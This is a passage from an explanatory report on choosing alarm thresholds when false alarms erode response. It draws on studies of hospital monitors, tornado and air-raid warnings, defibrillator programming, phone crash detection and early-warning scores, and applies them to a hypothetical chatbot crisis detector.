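In the simplest version of the model, every forecast probability from 0 to 100 percent is equally common, and q equals the threshold, so a boy who calls at 10 percent gets a response to 10 percent of his alarms. When acting costs almost nothing compared with the loss, the best threshold is 1 ÷ √3, or about 58 percent. For the village, where acting costs a tenth of the loss, it is 59 percent. The table shows the average cost per forecast under the model's equations.

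| Policy | Alarms answered | Alarms that are false | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | – | – | $300 |
| Call at 10%, villagers always respond | 100% | 45% | $57 |
| Call at 10%, response depends on the threshold | 10% | 45% | $276 |
| Call at 59%, response depends on the threshold | 59% | 21% | $199 |

Raising the threshold saves the village $77 per forecast, or 28 percent. Keeping the old threshold and getting the villagers to answer every alarm would save $219, so an owner who can get people to respond again should try that before accepting more missed emergencies.

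Roulston and Smith then vary how quickly response falls and how often confident forecasts occur. When acting costs 1 percent of the loss, the best threshold can be about 30 percent, and using it instead of a 1 percent threshold cuts the average cost by more than half. When acting costs half the loss, adjusting the threshold saves little under any conditions. The adjustment is large when acting costs little relative to the loss, the event is fairly common and people are moderately intolerant of false alarms. Very intolerant people respond only to near-certain warnings, which may be too rare for any threshold to help much.

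In this model, "fairly common" means a base rate above about 40 percent, far higher than is typical in crisis detection. When events are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, the saving falls below 5 percent. Roulston and Smith place the UK Met Office's 60 percent threshold in that range, so even if it reflects public distrust, it saves little compared with a lower one. However, they assume that confident forecasts become scarce as events become rarer. A detector that separates emergencies from other cases well can still give high probabilities to rare events, so the correction could be larger there.

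Any correction for people who respond less after false alarms should change the threshold and not the probability. Roulston and Smith argue that forecasters who issue probabilities should always report their best estimate. If a forecaster lowers a 20 percent estimate to 10 percent to avoid a false alarm, everyone who uses the forecast gets a wrong number, including people who would have responded to every warning.

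### Alarms at work

Most of the alarms hospital staff hear are needless. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* cites earlier research that found more than 90 percent of alarms in paediatric intensive care, and more than 70 percent in adult intensive care, were not relevant to the patient's safety. In *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) timed nurses' responses in a children's hospital. Fewer than 1 percent of the alarms required action, and nurses took more than 10 minutes on average to respond.

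That average does not show that nurses had stopped paying attention. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, nurses in the study took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes to respond to others. They were using the type of alarm to decide which ones could wait. Response times also rose by 15 percent with each hour of a shift, which suggests that tiredness contributed.

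The high override rates for medication alerts are also hard to interpret, because many overrides are correct. To demonstrate alarm fatigue, a study has to show that earlier false alarms make people slower to answer real alarms or more likely to ignore them. Bonafide and his co-authors suggested that long-term exposure to needless alarms may matter more than exposure in the preceding hours. If so, a week with fewer alarms might not restore people's responsiveness.

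*Reducing alarm fatigue* (Hussain, Dewey and Weibel, 2017) describes a 2010 case in which an agitated intensive-care patient kept pulling off a finger sensor. This set off an alarm each time, and staff stopped paying attention. When the patient's breathing and heart rate later began to rise and their blood oxygen fell, alarms sounded for an hour without a response. The patient suffered severe brain damage. The case shows how false alarms can cause staff to miss an emergency, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

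Laboratory studies can control how reliable an alarm is. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) cites two from 1995. One examined operators who delayed their response to unreliable alarms. The other, on operators who ignored them, found that people respond roughly in proportion to how likely they think an alarm is to be real, a pattern called probability matching.

Probability matching would sharply reduce the number of people reviewers reach using the chatbot detector from the first section. At the low threshold, the detector finds 1,425 of the 1,500 people with signs of suicidal planning, but only 4.5 percent of its alarms are correct. If reviewers opened only 4.5 percent of the alarms, chosen without regard to their content, they would reach about 65 of those people. Under the same rule, they would reach about 161 at the middle threshold and about 538 at the high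 threshold, even though the detector finds only 1,050 at the high threshold. Real reviewers can probably do better, as the nurses did, by using other information to pick out the serious cases.

A higher threshold can create a different problem by leading staff to rely too much on the alarm. Hussain and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm as though it were real, from reliance, which is taking no precautions because no alarm has sounded. False alarms weaken compliance, but an alarm that is nearly always right can encourage so much reliance that staff stop checking the patient's readings themselves and may lose the skill to do so. They are then less likely to notice an emergency the alarm misses. The researchers recommend that a monitor be inaccurate enough to keep nurses watching. Regular drills, which they also mention, seem a safer way to preserve those skills than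 deliberate errors.

### Warnings to the public

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and researchers disagree about whether this makes people less likely to take shelter. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings. Controlling for other factors, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more expected injuries. Casualties are only indirect evidence of how people responded to warnings.

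Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events and compared their answers with each county's record of false warnings over about three years. Their model implies that the odds of taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower where the share of false warnings was 10 percentage points higher. How often people thought false alarms occurred did not predict what they did. Nearly 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most of the areas were false. Only 11 percent of the sampled households took part, and the researchers urged caution about the result.

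Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no evidence that false alarms made people respond less. They ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and matched the answers to county records. The actual share of false warnings did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely also notice more of the false ones. After a false alarm, people reported more relief and gratitude but no more anger. About 58 percent said they would be more likely to heed future warnings, while 38 percent said they would second-guess them.

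These results don't rule out a cry-wolf effect. On average, 87 or 88 percent of the warnings in participants' counties had been false, and about 30 percent of participants lived where every warning had been false. The surveys therefore included few people who were used to reliable warnings. They also relied on people to remember what they had done and predict what they would do. Still, among the reasons people gave for not acting, not believing the alert was accurate (11 percent) was less common than believing the storm was no threat (33 percent).

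The US National Weather Service has nonetheless moved towards fewer false alarms. Lim and colleagues note that the share of warnings that are false and the share of tornadoes detected have both fallen since 2012. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* links the concern about false alarms to the deadly 2011 season, when almost 80 percent of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false. But fewer warnings will not necessarily restore trust. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, reduced trust in the service, and that lower trust reduced people's intention to respond.

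*Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023), the largest study of actual behaviour, tracked the movement of 17 million mobile devices around more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. People moved quickly after alerts at first, but much less in the later months. The researchers found that a switch to sheltering underground or indoors did not explain the decline. They estimate that response to the alerts prevented 35 to 45 percent of potential civilian casualties, and that 8 to 15 percent of the casualties in later months could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at the start.

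The decline also occurred where alerts were more accurate, and response was weakest where people had recently spent the longest time under alert. This differs from the cry-wolf model, in which response depends only on the share of alarms that are false. People may also tire of justified alarms. If so, raising the threshold helps partly because it produces fewer alerts. Making each alert shorter or confining it to a smaller area could also help, without missing more attacks.

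### Why response falls in some settings and not others

The number of alarms may explain much of the difference. Counties in the surveys by Lim and colleagues averaged about 12.6 tornado warnings over five years, while a hospital nurse can hear many alarms in one shift and Ukrainians received repeated alerts for months. The share of false alarms also differs, from about three-quarters of tornado warnings to more than 99 percent of monitor alarms in the children's hospital.

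The burden of responding probably matters too. People usually shelter from tornadoes briefly, a few times a year, and feel relieved when nothing happens. A nurse leaves other work undone each time she answers a needless alarm. None of these studies varied the burden of responding while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation is only a plausible inference.

The evidence on explaining false alarms is weaker. Trainor and colleagues note that the National Weather Service has no system for telling the public that a warning was false, or why. When they asked people to define a false alarm, 41 percent described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen, and 35 percent described a warning issued without good cause. An explanation might move people from the second view to the first, but neither definition predicted whether people took protective action. In Ukraine, response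 to alerts was nearly twice as large on days when the government also sent special nationwide messages about Russian operations. Those messages may have increased response, but the danger may also have been more obvious on those days.

Public expectations can differ between countries. *Mobile Alert and Warning in the United States and Japan* describes a workshop in Japan where participants thought authorities should send alerts even if some turn out to be a "swing and miss". An owner should therefore be careful about applying a response rate measured in one country to another.

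### When the machine acts alone

BART's trains slow down automatically after an earthquake alarm, whether or not anyone believes it, so a false alarm doesn't make the next slowdown less likely. The cry-wolf correction is therefore unnecessary for individual alarms in such a system, unless people can disable the system, opt out of it or hide the signals it depends on.

Cazares collects examples of people disabling alarms that annoyed them. In 1987, an Iraqi jet attacked a US warship off Bahrain and killed 37 sailors. Someone on the ship had turned off a radar warning's audible alarm because it beeped so often, and the operator was looking away when the visual warning appeared. The same year, an Amtrak collision killed 15 people, and investigators found that someone had wrapped tape around a warning whistle in the locomotive cab. In 2006, controllers at Los Angeles International Airport turned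 off a system's audible alert after a false alarm, and two days later two planes narrowly missed each other on the ground. All three systems were meant to alert people, but a train operator tired of needless slowdowns could also switch off an automatic brake.

People who fear that a message could bring the police to their home may also write less openly when a crisis detector monitors their conversations, or switch to another service. The loss may be greatest among people in real danger, who have the most to hide, and the detector's records would not show it. If concealment and opting out hid a fifth of all emergencies, a detector that found 90 percent of the rest would have a measured sensitivity of 90 percent but would find only 72 percent of all emergencies.

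For automated action, the owner should therefore replace the response rate with coverage, the share of emergencies that the system can still monitor and act on. A higher threshold helps if it keeps more people in the system. If people leave because they object to any monitoring, a higher threshold will cause the system to miss more emergencies without bringing those people back.

### Measuring the loss and adding it to the costs

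Hussain and colleagues propose choosing the alarm setting that leads the hospital team, rather than the machine alone, to make the best decisions. This requires knowing how the team's behaviour changes with the setting. They found no mathematical model that predicts this, so owners have to measure it.

The most useful measure is the share of real alarms that people answer in time to help, recorded separately from the share of false alarms they answer. Surveys of trust are a poor substitute, because the tornado studies found that people's impressions of false alarms bore little relation to the record. Video, staff logs and phone location data show behaviour more directly. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (2025), for example, uses anonymised mobile network data from Chile to study whether people respond differently to first and follow-up alerts.

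The owner also needs a comparison to tell whether false alarms are reducing response, since it can also fall because staff are tired or the danger has changed. One option is to use slightly different thresholds in similar hospital wards. Hussain and colleagues point out that testing clearly unsafe settings would be unethical, but a narrow range may be acceptable. They cite one hospital unit that made its alarms less sensitive with no apparent harm.

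Researchers can also study accidental false alerts. In October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system misclassified a planned military explosion as a magnitude-5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner surveyed 1,043 people shortly afterwards for *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*. Such a survey can compare people who received the alert with people who did not, because the alert covered only part of the country.

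Once the owner has response rates, the net-benefit formula becomes:

net benefit = share of real alarms answered × emergencies caught − share of false alarms answered × false alarms × cost ratio

Suppose the owner would now accept 30 false alarms to catch one emergency. If staff answer every alarm, the previous section's sensitive setting (8 emergencies caught, 60 false alarms) scores 8 − 60 ÷ 30 = 6 and its strict setting (6 caught, 20 false alarms) scores 6 − 20 ÷ 30 = 5.33, so the sensitive setting is better.

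Now suppose staff answer 90 percent of alarms at the strict setting but only 75 percent at the sensitive one. The scores fall to 4.8 for the strict setting and 4.5 for the sensitive one, so the strict setting is better. The two would tie if staff answered 80 percent of alarms at the sensitive setting. An owner who can't measure the response rate exactly may still know whether it is above or below that figure. Even ignored alarms can interrupt staff, so the owner should subtract the harm of the interruption for every false alarm, answered or not.

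The owner can also add the lost response to the harm of a false alarm and recalculate the threshold. The sensitive setting produces 40 more false alarms, and because response falls by 15 points, staff fail to answer 1.2 of the 8 emergencies it catches. Each additional false alarm therefore adds 0.03 missed emergencies. Before this adjustment, a false alarm counted as one-thirtieth (0.033) of a missed emergency. The total is now about 0.063, so the owner should accept only about 16 false alarms per emergency caught, and the threshold rises from 3.2 to about 6 percent.

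This adjustment needs regular review. Roulston and Smith note that people may react mainly to recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold changes over time. If better explanations or fewer needless alerts lead people to respond as they did before, the owner should remove the adjustment and lower the threshold again.

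## Acting at once, waiting for more evidence or asking a person

A single threshold gives a system only two choices, a full response or none. Most owners can also have a person look at the case first, have the device take a few more readings, or have the system ask the people involved whether they need help. Each option improves the estimate of how likely an emergency is before the system acts, but takes time, and any emergency may get worse in the meantime.

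### Two thresholds instead of one

Doctors face the same problem when they can treat, withhold treatment or order a test first. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) showed that this choice needs two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests only in between.

The ovarian cancer figures from earlier show how to find both thresholds. A missed emergency has a net cost of 80 and a false alarm a net cost of 5. Suppose that a review costs 1, takes no time and is always right. Compared with making the right decision for free, the average cost of each option is:

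ignore = 80 × p

act = 5 × (1 − p)

review = 1

Ignoring the case is better than reviewing it when p is below 1 ÷ 80, or 1.25 percent. Acting at once is better than reviewing when 5 × (1 − p) is below 1, which means p is above 80 percent. Review is best between those two values. Without a reviewer, the same figures gave a single threshold of 5.9 percent. With a reviewer, someone looks at many cases the system would have ignored, and many cases it would have acted on have to wait.

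Real reviewers are slower and make mistakes. Suppose that waiting for them loses a tenth of the benefit of acting, which is a cost of 8 in each emergency they confirm. Suppose also that they recognise 85 percent of emergencies and correctly dismiss 95 percent of other cases. The cost of review becomes:

review = 1 + p × (0.15 × 80 + 0.85 × 8) + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 5

The table shows how delay and error shrink the middle band.

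| Reviewer | Ignore below | Act at once above |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, no delay | 1.25% | 80% |
| Perfect, delay loses a tenth of the benefit | 1.4% | 31% |
| Makes errors, no delay | 1.8% | 22% |
| Makes errors, delay loses a tenth of the benefit | 2.0% | 16% |
| Makes errors, delay loses half of the benefit | 3.6% | 7.4% |

The band shrinks mostly from the top, because delay and wrongly dismissed cases do the most harm where emergencies are likely. If delay removes more than about 69 percent of the benefit, the band disappears and the single threshold of 5.9 percent applies again.

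A review is also pointless if its result can't change the decision. A text from the National Academies Press gives the example of an exercise test that leaves the probability of disease at 98 percent if the result is abnormal and 76 percent if it is normal. A doctor who would treat at either figure has no reason to order the test. Similarly, the imperfect reviewer can't change the decision when a case starts above about 28 percent. After the reviewer dismisses the case, the probability is still above 5.9 percent, so the system should act without asking, even if the review is free and instant.

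### A detector followed by a reviewer

For every million users, the chatbot detector from the first section raises 11,335 flags, of which 1,350 are correct. If the same imperfect reviewers check all of them, they confirm about 1,148 of the correct flags and 499 of the 9,985 wrong ones. Positive predictive value rises from 12 to about 70 percent. But the reviewers dismiss about 202 people who show signs of suicidal planning, so overall sensitivity falls from 90 to 76.5 percent.

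Reviewers who can only cancel alarms cannot raise sensitivity, so an owner who adds them without lowering the detector's threshold will miss more emergencies. The next table shows the effect of adding the same reviewers at each of the three thresholds from the first section, assuming that each review takes five minutes.

| Detector's threshold | Flags to review | Hours of review | Real cases confirmed | False alarms left | Positive predictive value | Overall sensitivity |
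|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,049 | 171 | 893 | 50 | 95% | 59.5% |
| Middle | 11,335 | 945 | 1,148 | 499 | 70% | 76.5% |
| Low | 31,380 | 2,615 | 1,211 | 1,498 | 45% | 80.8% |

The middle threshold with review misses fewer people and produces fewer false alarms than the high threshold without it, which finds 1,050 people and produces 999 false alarms, but it requires 945 hours of work a week. Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds about 3 hours of review for each additional person confirmed, and lowering it from middle to low adds about 26.

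If each reviewer can spend 30 hours a week reading cases, the middle threshold requires about 32 reviewers per million users. A service with 900 million weekly users would need more than 28,000. Human review is more practical for a narrower group of cases. For example, OpenAI has people check a case before ChatGPT notifies a user's chosen contact.

Average hours also understate the staff needed. Spread evenly over the week, 945 hours keeps between five and six people busy at any moment. With exactly six on duty, a queue would form on a busy evening, and delays would grow when the most people needed help. The owner needs spare capacity or a rule for cases that nobody opens in time. If the wait is likely to use up most of the benefit of acting, the system should treat the case as though it had no reviewer and apply the single threshold.

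### Taking more readings

A device can also gather more evidence itself. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the formal method, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War. After each reading, the device updates the likelihood ratio for all the readings so far. It acts if the ratio reaches an upper limit, dismisses the case if the ratio falls to a lower limit, and otherwise takes another reading.

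Let α be the share of non-emergencies on which the owner will tolerate a false alarm, and β the share of emergencies the owner will tolerate missing. Wald's limits are approximately:

upper limit = (1 − β) ÷ α

lower limit = β ÷ (1 − α)

For 1 percent false alarms and 10 percent misses, the upper and lower limits on the likelihood ratio are 90 and about 0.1. Suppose 80 percent of readings are abnormal in an emergency and 20 percent otherwise. Each abnormal reading multiplies the ratio by 4, and each normal one divides it by 4. The system therefore acts once abnormal readings outnumber normal ones by four, and dismisses the case once normal readings outnumber abnormal ones by two.

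The table keeps the rule for dismissing cases and varies how large a lead of abnormal readings the system needs before it acts.

| Lead needed to act | Average readings in an emergency | False alarm rate | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 23.8% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 0.4% | 6.2% |

Each step takes about one and a half more readings and cuts false alarms to a quarter. Almost any owner would accept the wait if a reading takes a second, but if it takes an hour, as a repeat blood test might, the wait could do more harm than the false alarms.

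Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average. The proof assumes that the readings are independent. Six readings from a loose sensor are closer to one reading repeated six times, so counting them as independent makes the likelihood ratio rise much faster than the evidence justifies.

### Waiting in implanted defibrillators

The best evidence on waiting comes from implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs), devices that monitor a patient's heartbeat and treat dangerous rhythms without asking anyone. An ICD can deliver a burst of rapid pacing, which the patient may not feel, or a painful shock. Its detection works much like a sequential test. *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific* explains that the device classes each of the ten most recent intervals between heartbeats as fast or slow. Doctors choose the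 heart rate that counts as fast and how long a fast rhythm must last before treatment starts.

Doctors used to believe that preventing sudden death required low heart-rate thresholds and short waits before treatment, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*. For the sake of speed, they accepted more inappropriate treatment, such as shocks for a fast but harmless rhythm.

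The MADIT-RIT trial tested that belief by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to one of three ICD settings and following them for an average of 1.4 years. All the patients had an ICD as a precaution and had not yet had a life-threatening rhythm.

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment at 170–199 beats per minute | After 2.5 seconds | None, monitoring only | After 60 seconds |
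| Treatment at 200–249 | After 1 second | After 2.5 seconds | After 12 seconds |
| Treatment at 250 or more | After 1 second | After 2.5 seconds | After 2.5 seconds |
| Patients given inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Deaths | 34 of 514 (6.6%) | 16 of 500 (3.2%) | 21 of 486 (4.3%) |

Compared with conventional settings, the high-rate setting cut the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by 79 percent and the risk of death by 55 percent. The delayed setting reduced inappropriate treatment by almost as much. Its 44 percent reduction in deaths could have been due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 70 percent reduction to a 2 percent increase.

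The evidence on deaths is limited because there were only 71, and the trial's main purpose was to measure inappropriate treatment. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), a summary of the results, called the findings on deaths "hypothesis generating". It also noted that appropriate treatments had fallen without any increase in harm, which suggests that many of the slower dangerous rhythms stop by themselves. It raised the possibility that unnecessary pacing, and not only unnecessary shocks, harms patients.

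Later work supports the explanation that many rhythms stop without treatment. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) describes a further analysis of MADIT-RIT in which the longer wait let many rhythms end on their own. Patients whose rhythms persisted still got treatment, and neither fainting nor deaths increased. Under the conventional setting, the device's records would have counted many unnecessary treatments as correct alarms, because the rhythm was real even though the patient didn't need treatment. A faster detector will therefore seem more useful to an owner who defines the emergency as "a dangerous rhythm has started" than to one who defines it as "a dangerous rhythm will not stop without help".

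Other studies had similar results. In PREPARE, an earlier study also reviewed by De Sensi and colleagues, 9 percent of patients with longer detection times and less aggressive settings received a shock in the first year, compared with 17 percent of the comparison group. ADVANCE III randomly assigned patients to treatment after 18 of 24 fast intervals or after 30 of 40. The longer wait reduced treatments by 37 percent. According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, it also reduced inappropriate shocks without making patients more likely to faint.

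Cardiologists now recommend that implanted defibrillators (ICDs) wait before treating a fast heart rhythm. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2019), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, give settings for each manufacturer's devices. For a Boston Scientific ICD in a patient with no history of the slower dangerous rhythms, they offer two options. One is to treat rates above 200 beats per minute after 2.5 seconds. The other is to treat rates above 185 after 12 seconds and rates above 250 after 5 seconds. The European Society of Cardiology (2022) also recommends settings that avoid unnecessary treatment.

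The wait is shorter at higher heart rates because the patient's circulation may fail sooner. One clinic's devices, whose settings appear in *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy*, only monitor between 170 and 200 beats per minute, wait about 9 seconds above 200, and wait less above 250. These are the three options in the earlier calculation, and a faster heartbeat raises both the probability of an emergency and the harm from delay.

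Many patients still have older settings. Saleh, Arnold and colleagues, in *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, examined 1,815 European devices implanted between 2018 and 2022 and found that 68.7 percent did not meet the recommended standard. In Italy, the manufacturer's defaults seem to have mattered more than published advice. Perrotta, Calò and colleagues, in *Adherence to consensus-based implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming and impact on therapy delivery*, found that 0.3 percent of Boston Scientific devices met all the high-rate criteria before the company changed its factory settings in June 2020, compared with 15 percent by 2023. Doctors rarely changed a device's settings once it was in use.

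Stiles and colleagues describe a bias that may make people reluctant to wait. Patients never find out that they avoided an unnecessary shock, but a defibrillator that fails to treat a deadly rhythm records the event in detail. Stiles and colleagues had received reports of such failures under their earlier recommendations and revised some settings in response, but they decided that trials and large registries should count for more than individual cases. Anyone who runs a crisis detector and reviews only the emergencies it missed will have the same incentive to lower the threshold after each one.

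These results apply to patients with no previous life-threatening rhythm, and to an emergency that often ends by itself within seconds. They give much less reason to wait when the danger usually grows until someone intervenes.

### Letting the person cancel

With a cancel window, the system announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless someone stops it, so the person at risk can review the decision. This works best when people in a real emergency can't respond and everyone else can, because silence is then strong evidence of an emergency.

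A wearable defibrillator, which patients use while doctors decide whether they need an implant, sounds a warning before it delivers a shock, and a conscious patient can press a button to prevent the shock. In a European registry of 781 patients that De Sensi and colleagues describe, 10 patients received appropriate shocks, while 22 used the button to stop 47 other shocks. Of those 47 episodes, 23 began in the upper chambers of the heart and did not need a shock. The other 24 were sustained dangerous rhythms in 12 patients. A cancellation therefore showed that the patient was conscious at that moment, but not that the device had misread the heartbeat or that the danger was over.

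Crash detection on phones also gives people a chance to cancel before it calls for help, but with less success. When an iPhone or Apple Watch detects what seems to be a severe car crash, it shows an alert for 10 seconds and then starts another 10-second countdown. If nobody cancels, it calls the emergency services (MacRumors, 2023). Apple introduced the feature in September 2022, and skiers' falls began to set it off that winter.

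No national count of these calls exists, but local figures give an idea of the burden:

| Place | Period | Automated or false calls |
|---|---|---|
| Summit County, Colorado | One weekend in December 2022 | 71 |
| Summit County, Colorado | One week in January 2023 | 185 |
| Pitkin County, Colorado | Winter 2022–23 | 15 to 20 a day |
| Cook County, Minnesota | From December 1 | 155 |
| A resort area in Nagano, Japan | December 16 to January 23 | 134 |
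| A ski area in Gifu, Japan | January 1 to 23 | 135 |

None of the 71 calls in Summit County involved an emergency, according to MacRumors (2022). Entrepreneur reports that the 185 calls there were about twice as many as the centre normally receives from all sources in a week. The Pitkin figure comes from The Colorado Sun, the Minnesota one from Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* and the Japanese ones from Digital Trends. These figures cover only the calls that got through, so they don't show how many people cancelled in time or how many real crashes the phones detected.

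Android Authority attributes the failure to skiers not noticing the buzzing or loud sounds through layers of clothing. Suppose that 95 percent of people badly hurt in a crash fail to cancel. If 10 percent of unhurt drivers also fail to cancel, not cancelling multiplies the odds of an emergency by 9.5. If 80 percent of unhurt skiers fail to cancel, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, and the countdown adds a 20-second delay but almost no information. An owner should test a cancel window in the places where false alarms happen, since its performance on a quiet road is a poor guide to its performance on a ski slope.

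Apple released an update in November 2022 that it said improved crash detection, but the calls continued in Colorado the next month, and Apple later released more updates. Some resorts put up signs asking visitors to update their devices or turn the feature off. Visitors who turned it off would also be without it on the drive home unless they remembered to turn it back on.

### Confirmation from a second signal

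Automated external defibrillators (AEDs), which bystanders and ambulance crews use on people who have collapsed, have to decide whether a shock would help. The American Heart Association set accuracy goals for them in 1997. It did not revise those goals when it updated its defibrillation guidelines in 2005, according to HMP Global Learning Network. A Philips manual lists them:

| Heart rhythm | Right decision | Goal |
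|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that pumps no blood | Shock | Above 90% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | Above 75% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Above 99% |
| Asystole, or no electrical activity | No shock | Above 95% |
| Other rhythms that a shock would not help | No shock | Above 95% |

These goals set a separate limit for each type of error, as do the limits in the section on costs. The strictest goal protects people with a normal rhythm, whom a shock could seriously injure. A needless shock to someone whose heart has stopped does less additional harm, though it interrupts chest compressions.

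Chest compressions add noise to the recording, which makes detection harder. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* reports that an algorithm that recognised every case of ventricular fibrillation in clean recordings recognised only 72 percent in recordings with this noise. Stopping compressions for each reading would remove the noise but also cut off the patient's blood flow.

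*Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage solution tested on 285 patients in the Paris area. The AED takes a 16-second reading while compressions continue. If that reading suggests a shock, rescuers pause and the device reads again for 5 seconds without noise from the compressions.

In the first stage, the device flagged 380 of 409 cases of ventricular fibrillation and wrongly flagged 117 of 1,465 cases in which a shock would not help. The second stage rejected 114 of the 117 wrong flags and only 6 of the 380 correct ones. The share of flags that were correct rose from 76 to 99 percent, while sensitivity fell from 92.9 to 91.4 percent. The main drawback was that needless checks interrupted compressions at least once in 28 percent of patients who had the first-stage reading, for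 a median of 10 seconds each.

This confirmation worked well because pausing removed the main cause of the first stage's errors. In the study of noisy recordings, adding more models helped little. A single model that cleaned up the recording raised sensitivity for ventricular fibrillation to 94.1 percent, and a cascade of further models raised it only to 94.6 percent. All the models worked from the same noisy recording, and the additional ones introduced about as many errors as they corrected.

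Emergency shutdown systems in industrial plants usually take a second reading at the same time as the first, from another sensor. If a plant shuts down whenever either of two pressure sensors reads past the limit, it rarely misses an emergency but has more false shutdowns. If both must read past the limit, it has fewer false shutdowns but misses more emergencies. Many plants therefore use three sensors and shut down when any two read past the limit.

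Suppose that each sensor wrongly signals danger 1 percent of the time when there is none, and fails to signal 1 percent of the time when there is. If their errors are independent:

| Rule | False shutdowns | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two-out-of-three voting reduces both errors, and the plant can keep running while engineers repair one sensor. But the figures are correct only if the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a blocked pipe or a wrong calibration. The error rate under two-out-of-three voting is then about 0.12 percent, four times as high, and most of it comes from the shared cause. More sensors of the same kind can't bring it below 0.1 percent, but a sensor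 that measures temperature instead of pressure might. Shared causes can also affect a seismic network. Communications faults corrupted the readings of three of the five stations behind the false alert in Nevada.

People who check alerts can also make the same errors as the detector. According to Livermore Fire, dispatchers who receive a crash alert try to call the phone back. The call usually provides new information, but a skier who didn't notice the countdown through a thick jacket may not notice the call either.

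In the chatbot example, the positive predictive value of 70 percent assumed that reviewers correctly dismiss 95 percent of wrong flags. The harmless conversations that reach reviewers are the ones that looked dangerous to the detector, and the same wording may mislead the reviewers. If they dismiss only 70 percent of wrong flags, nearly 3,000 false alarms will remain instead of 499, and the positive predictive value will be 28 percent. The owner should measure reviewers' accuracy on flagged cases and let them see something the detector did not use, such as the rest of the conversation. It may also help to hide the detector's score until reviewers have made their own judgement.

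## Hospital early-warning scores: setting a threshold under limited staff time

Hospitals have good data on how many extra calls a lower threshold creates for staff, but much less evidence on whether answering those calls prevents deaths.

### How NEWS2 works

The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) is the standard score in England, where the National Health Service required it in 2019 for all adults in acute hospitals. A nurse measures six vital signs, gives each 0 to 3 points depending on how abnormal it is, and adds 2 points if the patient is receiving oxygen. The total ranges from 0 to 20. The table shows the scores for an invented patient with a chest infection, based on the chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

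| | Range that scores 0 | 8 a.m. | Points | Noon | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 22 | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 95% | 1 | 93% | 2 |
| Extra oxygen | None | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 118 | 0 | 115 | 0 |
| Pulse | 51–90 | 104 | 1 | 112 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 38.4 | 1 | 38.4 | 1 |
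| **Total** | | | **5** | | **7** |

At 8 a.m. the patient needs an urgent assessment by someone competent to treat acutely ill patients. By noon, two small changes have raised the score to 7, and the response team must include staff with critical care skills, such as managing an airway. If a nurse gives the patient oxygen and the saturation rises to 96 percent, the score stays at 7, because the 2 points for oxygen replace the 2 for low saturation.

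The total also determines how often nurses repeat the measurements. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets the minimum at every 12 hours for a score of 0, every 4 to 6 hours for 1 to 4, and every hour for 5 or more. A single sign that scores 3, such as new confusion, also calls for hourly checks and an urgent ward review, even if everything else is normal.

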